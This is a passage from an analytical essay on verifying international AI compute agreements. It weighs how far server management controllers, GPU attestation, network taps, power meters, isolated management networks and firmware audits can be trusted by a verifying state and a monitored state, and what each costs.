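This gives n ≈ 61. The hashes are on the GPU, so the controller would not have to deliver them. The controller could still matter earlier, when GPU firmware is installed, because on some servers the firmware arrives through it. The GPU's own signature check would have to reject firmware without the logging.

Host logs show which programs ran and when. The operating system writes them, so they do not normally pass through the controller. But anyone with full access to the controller can use it to take over the host and change the logs. The logs can therefore be trusted only if both the host and the controller can be trusted.

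GPU attestation depends less on the controller. A controller or host that relays the report can lose or withhold it, but cannot alter it without invalidating the GPU's signature. A missing report is easy to notice. The verifying state still has to trust the GPU's maker, and the report covers the firmware, not what the GPU is being used for.

The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending today's piecemeal attestation to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could view. The attestation would have to include the controllers, because otherwise the operator could present a clean report for every GPU while the controllers ran unknown firmware. An independent checking chip could provide the controllers' part of the attestation.

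### The cable that the taps might miss

Network taps copy data from the cable, so they do not rely on the controller's reports being true. However, they miss any traffic that travels over a different connection. Cankaya's working paper puts the taps on the ordinary network link and assumes that the owner cannot communicate with the servers in any other way. A management network with its own connection out of the building would violate that assumption.

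A controller's network port is slow by the standards of an AI cluster, but at one gigabit per second it could in theory carry a terabyte in about two hours and 13 minutes. Moving the data from the GPUs to the controller would probably take much longer, since reading a host's memory through HPE's iLO 4 was far slower than one gigabit per second.

A management network can also cross monitored perimeters inside the building. Cankaya suggests that, for a cluster that only runs finished models, each perimeter could be as small as a few hundred GPUs. If the owner divided the example cluster into 20 groups of 50 servers, each group would have its own taps and would have to be cut off from the other 19. An ordinary management network connects all 1,000 controllers, so it would cross all 20 perimeters. The owner would have to split it into 20 networks or put a tap on each crossing.

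Controllers that share the host's network port are less of a problem because their traffic passes through the same tap as everything else. The gateway would still need to recognise that traffic.

If limits on connection speed run on a card like NVIDIA's BlueField-3, they depend on the card's firmware. The card has a separate controller that can send it a new boot image, so a verifying state would also need to know who can give that controller orders.

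### Repeating the computation

Repeating the computation provides the evidence that depends least on the controller. A separate computer reruns the work from the inputs the owner declared and compares the result with the hash that the tap or GPU recorded earlier. If the owner's files are wrong, the results should not match, whichever computer stored the files.

The verifying state needs to repeat only a small part of the work. According to Cankaya and colleagues, if 0.1% of records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much work the cluster does. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might be able to fake a convincing record of training that never took place, so the verifying state would need further tests to detect this.

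The controller comes back in when a result is missing. Using figures that Meta published from training its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU work. The example cluster would have

8,000 × 24 / 50,000 ≈ 4

failures a day. The natural place to look for the cause is the controller's event log. Supermicro, for example, lists health events and records of host crashes among its controllers' functions. If the verifying state accepted that log as a sufficient explanation, part of its case would rest on the controller after all. It could instead compare the failure rate with that of similar clusters and ask to inspect some of the failed parts.

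### Controller power readings and an outside meter

Power readings can show whether a cluster is being used more heavily than its owner says. Each controller measures the power its own server draws, so the operator of a cluster with 1,000 servers can add up the readings without installing anything. A verifying state could compare the total with the reading from a meter on the cables that supply the servers.

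If the meter has an error of 1%, its reading for a 10-megawatt load could be off by 100 kilowatts in either direction, which is the full power of ten servers. When the controllers' total differs from the meter reading by less than this, the verifying state cannot tell whether the difference comes from the meter or from the servers.

Ten servers contain 80 GPUs. Shavit calculates that 82 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs could do all the computing for PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, in one year if they ran at their full theoretical speed. GPUs never reach that speed in practice, so it would take longer. Ten servers are therefore far too few for a leading model of 2026, but they could still do a substantial amount of work.

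The sum of honest controller readings might be more precise than the meter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reading has an error of 3%, or 300 watts. If the errors are random and unrelated, many cancel out, and the typical error in the total is

300 watts × √1,000 ≈ 9.5 kilowatts,

which is about one server. But servers of the same model have the same kind of sensor. If every sensor reads 3% low, nothing cancels, and the total is wrong by

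300 watts × 1,000 = 300 kilowatts,

or 30 servers. The precision also disappears if someone has altered the firmware, because software turns the sensor's signal into the number that the controller reports.

The comparison is still worth making because a difference of 500 kilowatts would be well outside the meter's error and would need an explanation. A close match is weaker evidence, since it covers only the total and cannot show how much power each server used or what it was computing.

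Using more meters makes the measurement more precise. With 20 meters, each covering 50 servers, a 1% error is only 5 kilowatts per group, or the power draw of half a server. If the meters' errors are unrelated, the typical error in the total is about 22 kilowatts, or roughly two servers. But 20 meters with the same calibration fault would measure the total no more accurately than one, so the two states should test them against a reference that does not come from the meters' manufacturer.

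The meters also have to be on the right cables, because a meter at the building's main connection would also count the power used by cooling equipment, network switches and storage. Baker and colleagues accept that power measurements leave fairly wide margins of error. They think such measurements suit an agreement in which a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

### What each state has to fear

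Cankaya's working paper assumes a worst case in which the monitored state and all the companies in its territory secretly work together to break the rules, while the verifying state and its own companies try to steal the monitored state's models, code and data. Cankaya also doubts that commercial vendors can protect their products against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

The paper's assumptions suggest that whether a controller's signature check protects the verifying state depends heavily on where the vendor is. If the vendor is in the monitored state, the government could have it sign altered firmware for the owner. Even a strict signature check would then not protect the verifying state. This would apply to an American cluster of Dell servers if China were the verifying state.

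If the vendor is in the verifying state, as it would be if the United States monitored a Chinese cluster of Dell servers, the signature check stops the owner from loading its own firmware. But the monitored state then has to worry that the vendor could use an update to read data on its machines or switch them off. A vendor in a third country might reassure both sides a little, unless one of them had more influence over that country.

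The verifying state has to worry only about evidence that passes through the controllers or depends on them, so it can reduce its risk by using other evidence. This does not help the monitored state, which has the controllers in its servers even without an agreement. An agreement could increase the monitored state's risk by requiring live reports from the controllers, which would need a connection out of the building, or by forbidding the owner to replace the controllers.

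Cankaya expects both states to behave as "covert adversaries", who cheat only if they think they can hide it. Such a state will not cheat if

(chance of being caught) × (cost of being caught) > expected gain.

The monitored state has some protection against spying, because its discovery could end the agreement. It has less protection against sabotage, because a government in a serious crisis might not mind being caught if it could first switch off 8,000 of its rival's GPUs.

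Some monitoring proposals would deliberately add an off switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schemes in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run before it can start. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen if one of the parties does not answer. A monitored state that already worried about its controllers would probably not want to give foreigners a second way to stop its work. Baker and colleagues also advise caution about monitoring methods that double as enforcement tools.

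When something goes wrong, it can also be hard to tell which of the two fears has come true. If 200 controllers stopped reporting at once, the monitored state might suspect foreign sabotage, while the verifying state might suspect the owner of hiding something. A faulty update could also cause this. Cankaya proposes that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agree on how to investigate a fault. For controllers, the investigation could include copying the flash chips before any repairs.

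### Isolating the management network

An isolated management network has no route to the vendor, the internet or the rest of the owner's company. Isolation mainly addresses the monitored state's fear, since nobody outside the network can read the controllers or send them commands, but signed updates could still be used for sabotage.

Baker and colleagues recommend isolating the verifying state's monitoring devices. A device without a connection cannot easily send secrets back to that state. The state also cannot easily send a message to many devices at once, an ability that might be useful for sabotage. The same reasoning applies to controllers.

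Isolating the management network does little against false evidence, because the operator is inside the network and has the passwords and the machines. If inspectors can confirm that the network has no outside connection, though, the verifying state does not have to tap it at the edge of the building.

Network switches for the example cluster's main controllers would cost about 0.04% as much as its GPUs. The controllers need 1,000 ports, or 21 switches with 48 ports each, which comes to $105,000 at an assumed price of $5,000 per switch. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100 GPU, which makes the 8,000 GPUs worth $240 million. Cankaya wants a complete monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Many clusters already have a separate management network and would only need to block its outside connections.

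If the verifying state wants regular readings from the controllers, the owner could send them through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. In one version that Cankaya describes, the sending side has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving side has no laser. A computer on the management network could collect the readings and send them through the diode. No command could come back the same way, but the diode would not make the readings more accurate.

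### Auditing the firmware

A controller image that both states had reviewed and built could in principle give the verifying state more reason to believe the power readings and the monitored state less reason to fear a hidden command.

Cankaya is sceptical of this kind of remedy. The working paper advises researchers to give low priority to general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics, and Cankaya says they failed with everything except extremely simple chips. A management controller that runs a full Linux system is far more complex than those chips. Attackers can even alter the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture, which leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is very hard to detect with a microscope.

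Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about joint vetting, but they are discussing purpose-built devices kept as simple as possible. An audit of a controller could easily miss a flaw, so neither state should base an important conclusion on the controller alone.

Most of the audit's cost is specialists' time. Ten people working for six months at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $1 million, or about 0.4% of the price of the example cluster's GPUs. Other clusters with the same servers could reuse the audit, but each new release would add to the cost.

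### Removing or disabling the controller

Removing the controllers would address the monitored state's fear most directly, but few existing servers would work properly without them. On many boards, the controller runs the fans and helps switch the server on. Oxide, an American company that designs complete server racks, replaces the conventional management controller with a smaller service processor, but its rack still needs traffic to and from that processor to start and operate. A simpler part is easier to examine, but the server still depends on it for power and cooling.

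Unplugging the controllers' network cables is more practical. A camera can confirm that a cable is missing, which is better evidence than a setting in the vendor's firmware. The owner would lose remote management, but that may be tolerable in a cluster of this size. With about four GPU failures a day, technicians could restart the affected servers by hand.

Unplugging the cables closes one possible way out for data, but the controller would keep running and might still reach the network through the host's port. The verifying state would also lose an easy source of power and inventory readings, though it would not have relied on them if it distrusted the controllers.

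### Measuring outside the server

Outside measurement addresses the verifying state's fear better than the other remedies do. Meters, taps and cameras are just as accurate if someone alters the controllers, although altered controllers can still change what the servers do. The monitored state gains little, because the foreign vendor's controllers are still in its servers.

Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and that taps on the much faster connections inside it would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. For the example cluster, counting only the price of the GPUs, that is under $24,000 for the external taps and about $0.5 million to $3.6 million for the internal ones. The external estimate may be too low for so small a cluster, since even one gateway has to be designed, built and tested.

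Power meters would probably cost less than the internal taps. With four servers per rack, the cluster would need 250 meters. Assuming each meter costs $2,000 installed, the total would be $500,000, or about 0.2% of the price of the GPUs. A meter with a 1% error would measure a rack's power to within 0.4 kilowatts, which is enough to show whether one server was busy or idle.

The monitored state would also have reason to fear new equipment from a rival state, because a meter or tap could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, open design, scan the devices for added parts, and take a random sample apart. A power meter needs no network connection, so inspectors could read its stored measurements when they visited, with the owner's staff beside them. They would learn about a violation weeks later than with a live connection, but the owner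 could see exactly what information left the building.
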